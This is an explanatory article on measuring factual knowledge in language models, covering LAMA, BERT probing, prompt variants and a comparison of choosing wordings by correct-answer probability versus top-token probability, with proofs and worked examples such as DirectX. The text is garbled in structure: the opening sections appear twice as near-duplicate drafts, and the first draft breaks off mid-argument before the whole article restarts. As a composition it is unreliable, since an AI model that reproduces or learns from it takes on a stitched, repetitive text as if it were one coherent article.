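# Choosing prompt wordings by correct-answer probability or by top-token probability, and the effect on measured model knowledge

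## How prompts are used to test what a model knows

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of which states facts, so it can often complete a sentence like "Dante was born in" with the right city. Since about 2019, researchers have used such completions to estimate how many facts a model has stored. But a model may complete one wording of a fact correctly and another incorrectly, so evaluators often try several wordings and keep one. How they choose it changes both the score and what they can conclude from it about the model.

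### The next-token distribution

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT, a 2018 Google model that features in most of the early work on factual knowledge, has about 30,000. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To generate a sentence, a program takes a token from this distribution (often the most probable one), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

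BERT's developers trained it to fill in a masked word anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides, rather than to continue a text from left to right as today's chatbots do. Like those chatbots, BERT outputs one probability for each token in its vocabulary, but the probabilities are for the blank.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the top five tokens for about thirty such blanks. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8% (converted here from log probabilities). All five are Italian cities, so the model has learned something about Conti, or at least about Italian names. The correct answer is Florence, but Rome ranks first by a margin that disappears when the log probabilities are rounded to one decimal, so the model fails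 this item on the usual test.

### Facts, templates and the standard test

The usual test splits a fact into a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). A template is a sentence that expresses the relation, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, such as "[X] was born in ___". Filling the slot with a subject gives a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The same template can therefore be used for every fact with that relation. A relation can also have several templates, such as "The birthplace of [X] is ___" for place of birth. Prompts that test the same fact with different wordings are called prompt variants.

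Some notation will save words later. Let x be the subject, t the prompt variant and y a candidate answer. Then p(y | x, t) is the probability that the model gives to y in the blank, once x fills the slot in t. The correct answer is y\*. The model's answer, ŷ, is the most probable token in the vocabulary V:

ŷ = argmax p(y | x, t), taken over all y in V

The model gets credit for the fact if ŷ = y\*, and a template's accuracy is the share of its relation's facts for which the model gets credit. This is essentially the formulation of Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, which built on the work of Petroni and colleagues. In one of the paper's examples, Jiang and colleagues asked BERT in three ways who makes DirectX, a set of programming tools for Windows. The correct answer is Microsoft.

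| Prompt variant | Most probable token | Its probability | Probability of "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the first and last rows, "Microsoft" has almost the same probability (0.110 and 0.108 before rounding), yet the model fails with "developed by" and passes with "created by" because the probability of "Intel" drops from 0.35 to 0.10. The standard test depends only on which token is most probable. A change of wording can therefore turn a failure into a success by making a wrong answer less probable, even if the right answer becomes no more probable.

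### The LAMA benchmark

The test became standard through LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper. Under their definition, a model knows a fact if it can correctly predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. LAMA draws its facts from four sources. Most later work uses T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The T-REx part of LAMA covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, about 34,000 in total, and the researchers wrote one template by hand for each relation.

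They also required every answer to be a single token, because scoring longer answers depends on settings, such as how to search for them and how to correct for their length, that would make the measurement less clear. To compare models with different vocabularies, they ranked only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared. When a question had several right answers, such as the neighbours of a country, they removed the other known right answers from the ranking before checking the one being tested.

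On T-REx, BERT-base scored 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. This was impressive at the time, because a conventional system that extracted facts from the relevant Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, reached only 33.8%. But a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object gets 22.0%. Scores also varied widely by type of relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on the two relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where many subjects go with many objects. The measure is strict because it counts only the model's first choice, and the right answer was in BERT's top ten about 60% of the time.

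LAMA is now mostly of historical interest, partly because its prompts are sentences with a blank to fill in. Current chatbots predict text from left to right, so they cannot use words that come after the blank, as in "___ and Tokyo are twin cities". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, avoided this problem by instructing the model to supply the missing word and then checking whether the generated text contained the correct answer.

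Scoring generated text can underestimate what a model knows if the scoring program misreads the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on school science questions with four options. Accuracy averaged 80% over four ordinary prompts but fell to 14% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scoring program read only the first character of each output, and the outputs now began with words like "Let" or "First". When the researchers recovered the final answers from the same outputs, average accuracy rose to 76% or 81%, depending on the method. A sharp drop in score under a new wording is therefore a reason to check the scoring program before drawing conclusions about the model.

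### Why one template gives a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues knew that their templates were not the best possible, because for some relations they had found alternatives that worked better, as well as some that worked worse. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and defended this by comparing the model to an ordinary database. A database that stores a relation under the name "works-for" returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the information.

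Jiang and colleagues suggested that a language model may fail to recall a fact if the prompt is worded quite differently from the text it learned the fact from. For example, a model that learned where Barack Obama was born from the sentence "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" might not complete "Barack Obama was born in" correctly.

If a model answers correctly under template t, at least one wording retrieves the fact, but if it fails, another wording might still succeed. The share of facts that the model gets right under t is therefore a lower bound on the share that it would get right under at least one wording.

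Treating this as a lower bound on *knowledge* also requires the much less certain assumption that a right answer shows the model has stored the fact. The 22.0% baseline produces many right answers without using the subject at all. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences it was trained on.

Still, many researchers came to treat measured accuracy as a lower bound on what a model knows, and so looked for better templates. If a failure may be the fault of the template, a better template gives a better estimate. Jiang and colleagues collected candidate wordings automatically and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of facts, which raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is \[MASK\]*, raised BERT-base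 to 48.6% with prompts tuned on known answers, then asked whether the tuning had encoded some of the answers in the prompts, a problem that needs its own section.

Like Petroni and colleagues' earlier work, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) argues that a favourable context brings out facts that a plain question misses. It tested 13 models, much stronger than BERT, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the first test, each model was given the passage that leads up to a fact in the original article and had to supply the next piece of information. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. The second test used ordinary questions, with no passage and no step-by-step reasoning, and the same models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Wording does not explain all of this gap, because the second test also required a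 model to be right most of the time on each of four questions, two of which swapped subject and object.

### How much wording matters now

Prompt wording is a problem for large, recent models as well as small, old ones, although the size of the effect depends heavily on what changes in the prompt and how one measures it.

The benchmark in *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest current equivalent of LAMA. It turns Wikidata facts into multiple-choice questions and tests 18 open-weight models with several neutral versions of the instruction, keeping the question, options and correct answer the same. Switching from the basic instruction to a concise one lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 37% to 10%, a drop of 26.5 percentage points, but raised Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct's from 23% to 38%, a gain of 14.8 points. Because the lead changes with the instruction,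 it is hard to say which model knows more, and clearly no single instruction suits both.

The options include "I don't know", and one of the other models chose it so often that it scored below chance. Some of the change in these numbers may therefore come from models switching to or from that option, with no change in which facts they could produce if required to answer.

Other studies report smaller effects from rewording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in ways that preserve their meaning, and found that paraphrases had little effect. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and the scores of most of the open-weight models by around a point or less. The exception was GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, which lost 5.7 points. Typos, broken-up words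 and stray characters around the prompt did most of the damage. Across all types of alteration, the paper reports that average performance fell by up to about 21%, and that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect in any of them.

I think *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) answers the question of whether a paraphrase matters.

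## How prompts are used to test what a model knows

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given some text. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of which states facts, so the model can often complete a sentence like "Dante was born in" with the right city. Since about 2019, researchers have used such completions to estimate how many facts a model has stored. But a model may complete one sentence correctly and another incorrectly, even though both require the same fact, so evaluators often try several wordings and keep one. How they choose it changes both the score and what they can conclude from it about the model.

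### The next-token distribution

Models handle text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. BERT, released by Google in 2018 and used in most of the early work on factual knowledge, has about 30,000. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. To generate a sentence, a program takes a token from this distribution (often the most probable one), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

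BERT's developers trained it to fill in a masked word anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides, whereas today's chatbots continue a text from left to right. Like a chatbot, BERT outputs one probability for each token in the vocabulary, in its case for the masked word.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) lists the top five tokens for some thirty such blanks, with their log probabilities. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence about 17% each, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. All five are Italian cities, so the model has learned something about Conti, or at least about Italian names. The correct answer is Florence, but the usual test counts this as a failure because Rome ranks first, by a margin that disappears when the percentages are rounded.

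### Facts, templates and the standard test

The usual test splits a fact into a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). A template is a sentence that expresses the relation, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, such as "[X] was born in ___". Putting a subject into the slot gives a prompt, the text that the model receives, so one template works for every fact with that relation. Several templates can express the same relation. For example, "The birthplace of [X] is ___" also expresses place of birth. Different wordings of a prompt for the same fact are called prompt variants.

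Let x be the subject, t the prompt variant and y a candidate answer. Then p(y | x, t) is the probability that the model gives to y in the blank, once x fills the slot in t. The correct answer is y*. The model's answer, ŷ, is the most probable token in the vocabulary V:

ŷ = argmax p(y | x, t), taken over all y in V

The model gets credit for the fact if ŷ = y*, and a template's accuracy is the share of its relation's facts for which the model gets credit. This is essentially the formulation that Jiang, Xu and colleagues used in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), building on the work of Petroni and colleagues. In one example, they asked BERT in three ways who makes DirectX, a set of programming tools for Windows. The correct answer is Microsoft.

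| Prompt variant | Most probable token | Its probability | Probability of "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft | 0.11 | 0.11 |

"Microsoft" has almost the same probability in the first and last rows (0.110 and 0.108 before rounding), yet the model fails with "developed by" and passes with "created by" because the probability of "Intel" falls from 0.35 to 0.10. The standard test depends only on which token is most probable, so a wording can turn a failure into a success by making a wrong answer less probable, without making the right one more probable.

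### The LAMA benchmark

The test became standard through LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019. They proposed that a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. LAMA draws its facts from four sources. Most later work uses T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The T-REx part of LAMA covers 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each, about 34,000 in all. The researchers wrote a single template by hand for each relation.

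Every answer in the test also had to be a single token, because scoring longer answers requires choosing how to search for them and how to correct for their length, and those choices would make the measurement less clear. To allow comparison between models with different vocabularies, the ranking included only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared. When a question had several right answers, such as the neighbours of a country, the ranking left out all the known right answers except the one being tested.

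On T-REx, BERT-base scored 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. This was impressive at the time, since a conventional system that extracted facts from the relevant Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching up names, reached 33.8%. But a baseline that ignores the subject and always names the relation's most common object scored 22.0%, more than two thirds of either BERT model's score. Scores also varied widely by type of relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on the two relations that pair each subject with exactly one object, such as capitals, and 24.3% on relations where many subjects go with many objects. The scoring was strict because it counted only the top-ranked answer, and the right answer was in BERT's top ten about 60% of the time.

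LAMA is now mostly of historical interest, partly because its prompts are sentences with a blank to fill in. Current chatbots predict text from left to right, so they cannot use the words after the blank when they fill it, as in "___ and Tokyo are twin cities". In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) got around this by instructing the model to supply the missing word and then checking whether its output contained the correct answer.

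Scoring generated text can also understate what a model knows. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on science questions with four options. Accuracy averaged 80% over four ordinary prompts but fell to 14% with a prompt that asked for reasoning first, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. The score fell because the scoring program read only the first character of each output, and the outputs now began with words like "Let" or "First". When the researchers recovered the final answers from the same reasoning, the average went back to 76% or 81%, depending on the method. If a score collapses under a new wording, it is worth checking the scoring program before drawing conclusions about the model.

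### The lower-bound reading

Petroni and colleagues knew their templates were not the best possible. For some relations, they found alternatives that worked better and others that worked worse. They argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and compared this to querying a database. A database that stores a relation under the name "works-for" returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for", even though it contains the information.

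Jiang and colleagues gave a reason why a language model might fail to state a fact it has learned. A model may have learned where Barack Obama was born from a sentence such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii". It might then fail to give the birthplace when the prompt is worded quite differently, such as "Barack Obama was born in".

If a model answers correctly under template t, at least one wording retrieves the fact. If it fails, another wording might still succeed. The share of facts that the model gets right under t is therefore a lower bound on the share that it could get right using whichever wording works for each fact.

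Getting from there to a lower bound on *knowledge* requires also assuming that a right answer shows the model has stored the fact, which is much less certain. The 22.0% baseline already gets many answers right without using the subject. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might have learned which names tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences in its training data.

Still, the view that measured accuracy is a lower bound on what a model knows caught on. If a failure may be due to the template, a better template gives a better estimate, so the natural next step was to look for better templates. Jiang and colleagues collected candidate wordings automatically and kept the one with the highest accuracy on a separate set of facts, which raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*,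 raised BERT-base to 48.6% with prompts tuned on known answers, then asked whether the tuning had put some of the answers into the prompts.

Work on models newer than BERT also suggests that plain questions undercount stored facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. First they gave each model the passage that leads up to the fact in the original article, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. By this test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. Then they asked ordinary questions with no passage and no step-by-step reasoning, and the same models failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Not all of this gap comes from wording, because the second test required a model to be right most of the time on each of four questions, two of which swapped subject and object.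 Still, Petroni and colleagues made much the same argument about far weaker models, that a favourable context brings out facts a plain question misses.

### How much wording matters now

Prompt wording is a problem for larger, newer models as well as small, old ones, although the size of the effect depends heavily on what changes in the wording and how the effect is measured.

Zhao and colleagues expanded LAMA's 41 templates to 4,100 and repeatedly drew prompts from them at random. When the prompt began with four solved examples of the same relation, Llama 3 8B averaged 69%, and its best and worst draws differed by 12 percentage points.

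The benchmark of Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, is probably the closest current equivalent to LAMA. It turns Wikidata facts into multiple-choice questions and tests 18 open-weight models on them under several neutral versions of the instruction, keeping the question, the options and the correct answer the same. Switching from the basic instruction to a concise one lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score by 26.5 points, from 37% to roughly 10%, and raised Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct's by 14.8 points, from 23% to roughly 38%. Which of these two models appears to know more therefore depends on the wording of an instruction that has nothing to do with the facts being tested.

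The options include "I don't know", and one of the other models chose it so often that it scored below chance. Some of the change in these numbers may therefore come from models choosing that option more or less often, with no change in which facts they could produce if they had to give an answer.

In other studies, rewording usually had a smaller effect. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of well-known benchmarks in ways that preserve their meaning. They report that average performance fell by up to about 21%, and that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These figures cover far more than rewording, and most of the drop came from typos, spacing errors and stray characters around the prompt. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points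 and the open-weight models' scores by about a point or less, though GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect in any of them.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convincing explanation of how these results fit together. The study tested 13 models on reworded questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, after checking that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but in the worst case the answers to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. These switches go in both directions and largely cancel out. Calderon and colleagues compared overall distributions of performance, which cannot reveal switches that balance out.

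A follow-up, *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the switches were just noise, since models often give different answers to the same prompt. It sampled several answers to each of several wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within one wording.

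The follow-up also counted the questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, these made up 55% of the questions on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and 6% on SimpleQA (a set of hard factual questions). The SimpleQA figure is low because most models get most of its questions wrong whatever the wording.

A single paraphrase may be enough for an evaluator who wants only an average over a large benchmark, but it may not be enough to tell whether a model has a particular fact. Trying several paraphrases gives the evaluator several answers and no obvious way to decide which one counts. In the DirectX example, the result depends on how the wording is chosen. Choosing the wording that makes "Microsoft" most probable selects "___ released the DirectX", and the model answers correctly. Choosing the wording whose top token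 has the highest probability, whatever that token is, selects "DirectX is developed by ___", and the model answers "Intel".

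## The two selection rules and how their scores compare

If the evaluator chooses a wording separately for each fact, choosing by the probability of the correct answer can succeed where choosing by the probability of the top token fails, as happened with DirectX, but the reverse can never happen. If the evaluator has to use one wording for a whole relation, either rule can score higher.

### The definitions

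Let T be the set of prompt variants that an evaluator has for a fact with subject x and correct answer y*. The correct-answer rule keeps the variant

t_correct = argmax p(y* | x, t), taken over all t in T

The top-token rule keeps the variant

t_top = argmax m(x, t), taken over all t in T, where m(x, t) is the maximum of p(y | x, t) over all y in V

The score m(x, t) is the probability of the model's own answer under variant t, whether or not that answer is right. With either rule, the evaluator then applies the standard test to the selected variant, and the model gets credit only if y* is the most probable token. The correct-answer rule therefore does not guarantee a right answer, even though the evaluator used the answer key to choose the prompt.

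The evaluator can apply the correct-answer rule to a single fact only if they already have y*. This limits the rule to tests, because outside a test, someone who has the answer has no need to ask the model. Jiang and colleagues formulated the same maximisation to generate prompts, but they worked on training facts whose answers they had, hoping the resulting templates would also suit other facts.

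The top-token rule requires only the model's probabilities, so it also works on questions whose answers nobody has checked. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, used an equivalent procedure to classify texts. They found each label's highest probability under any prompt, then answered with the label whose highest probability was largest. Both procedures select the largest probability across all combinations of prompt and label, so they give the same answer.

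ConfSwitch, from *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), applies the idea to ways of running a model instead of prompt wordings. It produces up to three answers to each query, one of them after step-by-step reasoning, and keeps the most probable. Because an answer can be several tokens long, it compares answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* that such methods cannot be used with a closed model whose provider withholds the probabilities.

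### The DirectX example in full

Jiang and colleagues give the probabilities of BERT's top five tokens for each of the three DirectX prompts as natural logarithms. Raising e to each value recovers the probability, so the −1.06 for "Intel" under "developed by" becomes e^−1.06 = 0.346.

| Rank | DirectX is developed by ___ | ___ released the DirectX | DirectX is created by ___ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel 0.346 | Microsoft 0.170 | Microsoft 0.108 |
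| 2 | Microsoft 0.110 | They 0.088 | Intel 0.100 |
| 3 | IBM 0.063 | It 0.061 | default 0.052 |
| 4 | Google 0.033 | Sega 0.049 | Apple 0.032 |
| 5 | Nokia 0.028 | Sony 0.041 | Google 0.032 |

The top-token rule compares the three numbers in the first row and keeps "developed by", which leads the model to a wrong answer. The correct-answer rule compares the three numbers next to "Microsoft" and keeps "released", which leads the model to the correct answer.

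Grammar explains some of Intel's lead. Little except the name of a company or a person fits after "DirectX is developed by", and five company names together get 58% of the probability. The blank in "___ released the DirectX" can also be filled by a pronoun, and "They" and "It" together get 15%. A wording that allows fewer kinds of word tends to have a more probable top token, regardless of what the model has learned about DirectX.

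One remedy is to fix a list of possible answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, as Yang and colleagues do for classification tasks. Suppose the list contained only "Microsoft" and "Intel". Under "developed by", Intel's share would be 0.346 / (0.346 + 0.110), or 76%. Under "released", "Intel" is not in the top five, so its probability is at most 0.041 and Microsoft's share is at least 80%. The top-token rule would now keep "released", and its top answer, "Microsoft", would be scored as correct. A top-token score therefore means little unless the evaluator also states which answers were on the list.

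### Why per-fact scores have a fixed order

Per-fact selection means choosing a variant separately for each fact. Under per-fact selection, and leaving ties aside, the following holds for every model and every set of variants:

top-token score ≤ correct-answer score ≤ any-correct score

Proving this for one fact, where each score is 0 or 1, is enough because a dataset's scores are averages over its facts.

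To prove the left-hand inequality, suppose the top-token rule scores a hit. Then y* is the top token under t_top, and its probability there is the highest that any token has under any variant. No other variant gives y* a higher probability, so the correct-answer rule keeps the same variant and also scores a hit. For the right-hand inequality, suppose the correct-answer rule scores a hit. Then the model is right under the variant that the rule kept, and the any-correct score requires only that the model be right under at least one variant.

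A tie between two variants is not a problem. If both give y* the highest probability found anywhere, y* ranks at least joint first under both. The ranking could be affected only if y* exactly ties with a wrong answer, in which case the result depends on how the scoring program breaks ties.

The proof shows that any fact the model gets right under the top-token rule is also one it gets right under the correct-answer rule, which may add other correct facts. This is slightly stronger than showing that the percentage correct is at least as high under the correct-answer rule.

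DirectX is an example of a gap between the two rules. The gap between the correct-answer score and the any-correct score is less obvious, since it requires an evaluator with the answer key to choose a prompt that fails when another would have worked. Take two variants, A and B:

| Variant | Probability of y* | Most probable wrong answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | hit |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | miss |

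The correct-answer rule selects wording B because the right answer has a probability of 0.35 with B and 0.30 with A. The model still fails with B because the rule compares only the right answer's probability across wordings, while the test requires the right answer to be more probable than any other. The any-correct score counts the fact as a success because the model answers correctly with A.

The correct-answer and any-correct scores agree on a fact whenever some variant gives y* a probability above 0.5. The variant that the correct-answer rule keeps then gives y* at least that probability, and since the probabilities add up to 1, every wrong answer has less than 0.5, so the model is right under both scores. The two scores are therefore equal over the whole dataset if the model's top token always has more than half of the probability. They are also equal for questions with only two options,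 if the evaluator rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, because the right answer can then only win by having more than half.

The top-token rule lacks this protection. It selects the correct answer, y*, only if the highest probability y* receives under any wording exceeds the highest that any wrong answer receives under any wording. If one variant gives y* a probability of 0.55 and another gives a wrong answer 0.60, the rule keeps the variant with the wrong answer.

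The threshold of one half also fails for answers longer than one token if the evaluator corrects for length by taking the geometric mean. Suppose two answers have two tokens each, with total probabilities of 0.36 and 0.40. Their corrected scores are the square roots, 0.60 and about 0.63, so the first answer scores above one half but still ranks second. The order of the three scores still holds as long as the evaluator uses corrected scores both to choose the variant and to decide which answer ranks first.

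Adding a prompt variant can never lower the any-correct score, but it can lower the score under either selection rule, so a longer search for prompts does not always produce a higher score. With only "released" and "created by" available, the top-token rule gets DirectX right, but adding "developed by" turns that hit into a miss. Adding B to A also turns a hit into a miss under the correct-answer rule.

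### One variant for a whole relation

Evaluators more often use per-relation selection, choosing one template for all the facts of a relation, or choose one prompt for a whole dataset. In both cases, the correct-answer rule keeps the template with the highest average p(y* | x, t) over the facts, and the top-token rule keeps the template with the highest average m(x, t).

A relation with two facts and two templates shows that the fixed order no longer holds. The first two columns of numbers give the probability of the correct answer, followed by that of the strongest wrong answer.

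| Template | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Average for y* | Average for top token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0% |
| D | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 50% |

The correct-answer rule keeps C and scores 0%, while the top-token rule keeps D and scores 50% without access to the answers. The proof fails because it relied on one number being the largest in the grid for one fact. An average can be high because a few facts have very high probabilities or because there are many near misses.

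If an evaluator ranks templates by accuracy on the same facts used for scoring, the top-ranked template by definition scores at least as high as any other single template, including the one the top-token rule would keep. Yang and colleagues call it the optimal oracle prompt and treat it as the ceiling for any method that chooses one prompt per dataset. Jiang and colleagues also ranked templates by accuracy, but on separate facts, so their top-ranked template is not guaranteed to score highest on the facts used for scoring.

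With per-relation selection, the correct-answer rule is also useful outside tests. Someone who has the birthplaces of a thousand people can use them to find a good template and then ask the model about a person whose birthplace is missing. Per-relation selection can also take less computation, because the evaluator can choose the template on a small sample, while per-fact selection requires running every variant on every question.

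### Comparison with the average variant

The order of the scores does not show whether a selection rule does better than picking a variant at random. The choice of variant matters only for facts that some variants get right and others get wrong. A rule beats the average variant if, on those facts, the variant it picks is right more often than a randomly picked one would be.

With two variants, the top-token rule beats the average variant only if, when one is right and the other is wrong, the right one has the more probable top token more than half of the time. The rule does badly if some wording makes the model confident whatever the subject is. For example, two of three variants might get every birthplace right with a probability of 0.6, while the third answers "London" with a probability of 0.9 for everyone in a dataset where nobody was born in London. The average variant would score 67%,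 the top-token rule 0% and the correct-answer rule 100%.

Yang and colleagues warn of this kind of collapse in a closely related method, which keeps the prompt with the lowest entropy for each question. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. With two options, the lowest entropy and the highest top probability always pick the same prompt, but with three or more they can differ. If one prompt gives probabilities of 0.52, 0.48 and 0 and another gives 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225, the entropy rule picks the first and the top-token rule picks the second. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on 13 classification and multiple-choice datasets with 100 prompts each, the entropy method was among the better ones when the labels were balanced, though its results varied with which prompts were available. A method that keeps the prompt with the *highest* average entropy, and so roughly the least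 confident one, did no better than the average prompt. Both results suggest that confidence is somewhat useful for choosing prompts on ordinary tasks.

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) asked which diagnosis to believe when the same expert gives two conflicting ones. They started from a model in which a person samples several cues, goes with the majority, and is more confident the larger the majority is. Under this model, a confident decision is more likely to be right if most of a case's cues point to the truth (a "kind" case) and more likely to be wrong if most point the wrong way (a "wicked" case). Keeping the more confident decision should therefore help on kind cases and hurt on wicked ones.

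The researchers then looked at 102 radiologists who had read the same mammograms twice, months apart, and 13 clinicians who had done so with spine X-rays. When the two diagnoses conflicted, the more confident one was right more often than one picked at random in both groups. They found no clear sign of the expected harm on wicked cases.

For prompts, this suggests that the top-token rule should beat the average variant on facts that most wordings get right, and perhaps trail it on facts that most wordings get wrong. The analogy is loose, though, because a second reading of an X-ray is a fresh look at the same evidence, while a prompt's wording can make "London" a likely answer regardless of the subject.

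Results from models are mixed, and none is an exact test of the rule on factual prompts. Li and colleagues applied their version to Flan-T5, a language model from Google, and measured F1, a score for classification quality, on two datasets. Choosing among several prompts lowered F1 from 14.5 to 13.7 on political manifestos and from 37.1 to 36.5 on hate speech. With solved examples in the prompt, F1 rose from 13.0 to 13.3 on manifestos and from 40.1 to 41.0 on hate speech.

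Alazraki, Castrejon and colleagues (2023), in *How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA*, chose between models instead of prompts. Three models answered 1,000 questions about pictures and scored 34.6%, 47.1% and 49.4%, an average of 43.7%. Taking the most probable of the three answers for each question gave 49.2%, which is 5.5 points above the average, slightly below the best model alone, and 8.3 points below the any-correct score of 57.5%.

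Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, offer a reason the gains are so modest. They trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest estimate. This did about as well as a majority vote. The classifier was good at telling which questions the model could answer, but much worse at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the classifier ranked a right one above a wrong one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The top-token rule uses a different measure of confidence, but it also has to compare answers to the same question. Evidence pooled over many questions that a model is more often right when it is confident is therefore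 weak support for the rule.

The correct-answer rule can also score lower than the average variant, even though it uses the answer key. If every fact in a dataset looks like the one with variants A and B, the rule scores 0% and the average variant 50%. This happens when the wordings that make the right answer more probable make some wrong answer even more probable. DirectX is a mild example, since both "Microsoft" and "Intel" are more probable after "developed by" than after "created by". Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a similar pattern on several multiple-choice benchmarks, where the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together across models trained with different amounts of computing power. Still, a dataset made up mostly of such facts would be odd,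 and the right answer could rarely get more than half of the probability in it.

### Reporting a probability instead of accuracy

The score so far has been accuracy, but some evaluators report the average probability of the correct answer as well or instead. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from a model's training data to its answers, reports both, with the probability corrected for answer length. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the probability of the correct answer rises steadily during training, the average probability shows this progress throughout, while accuracy stays at zero until that answer becomes the most probable one.

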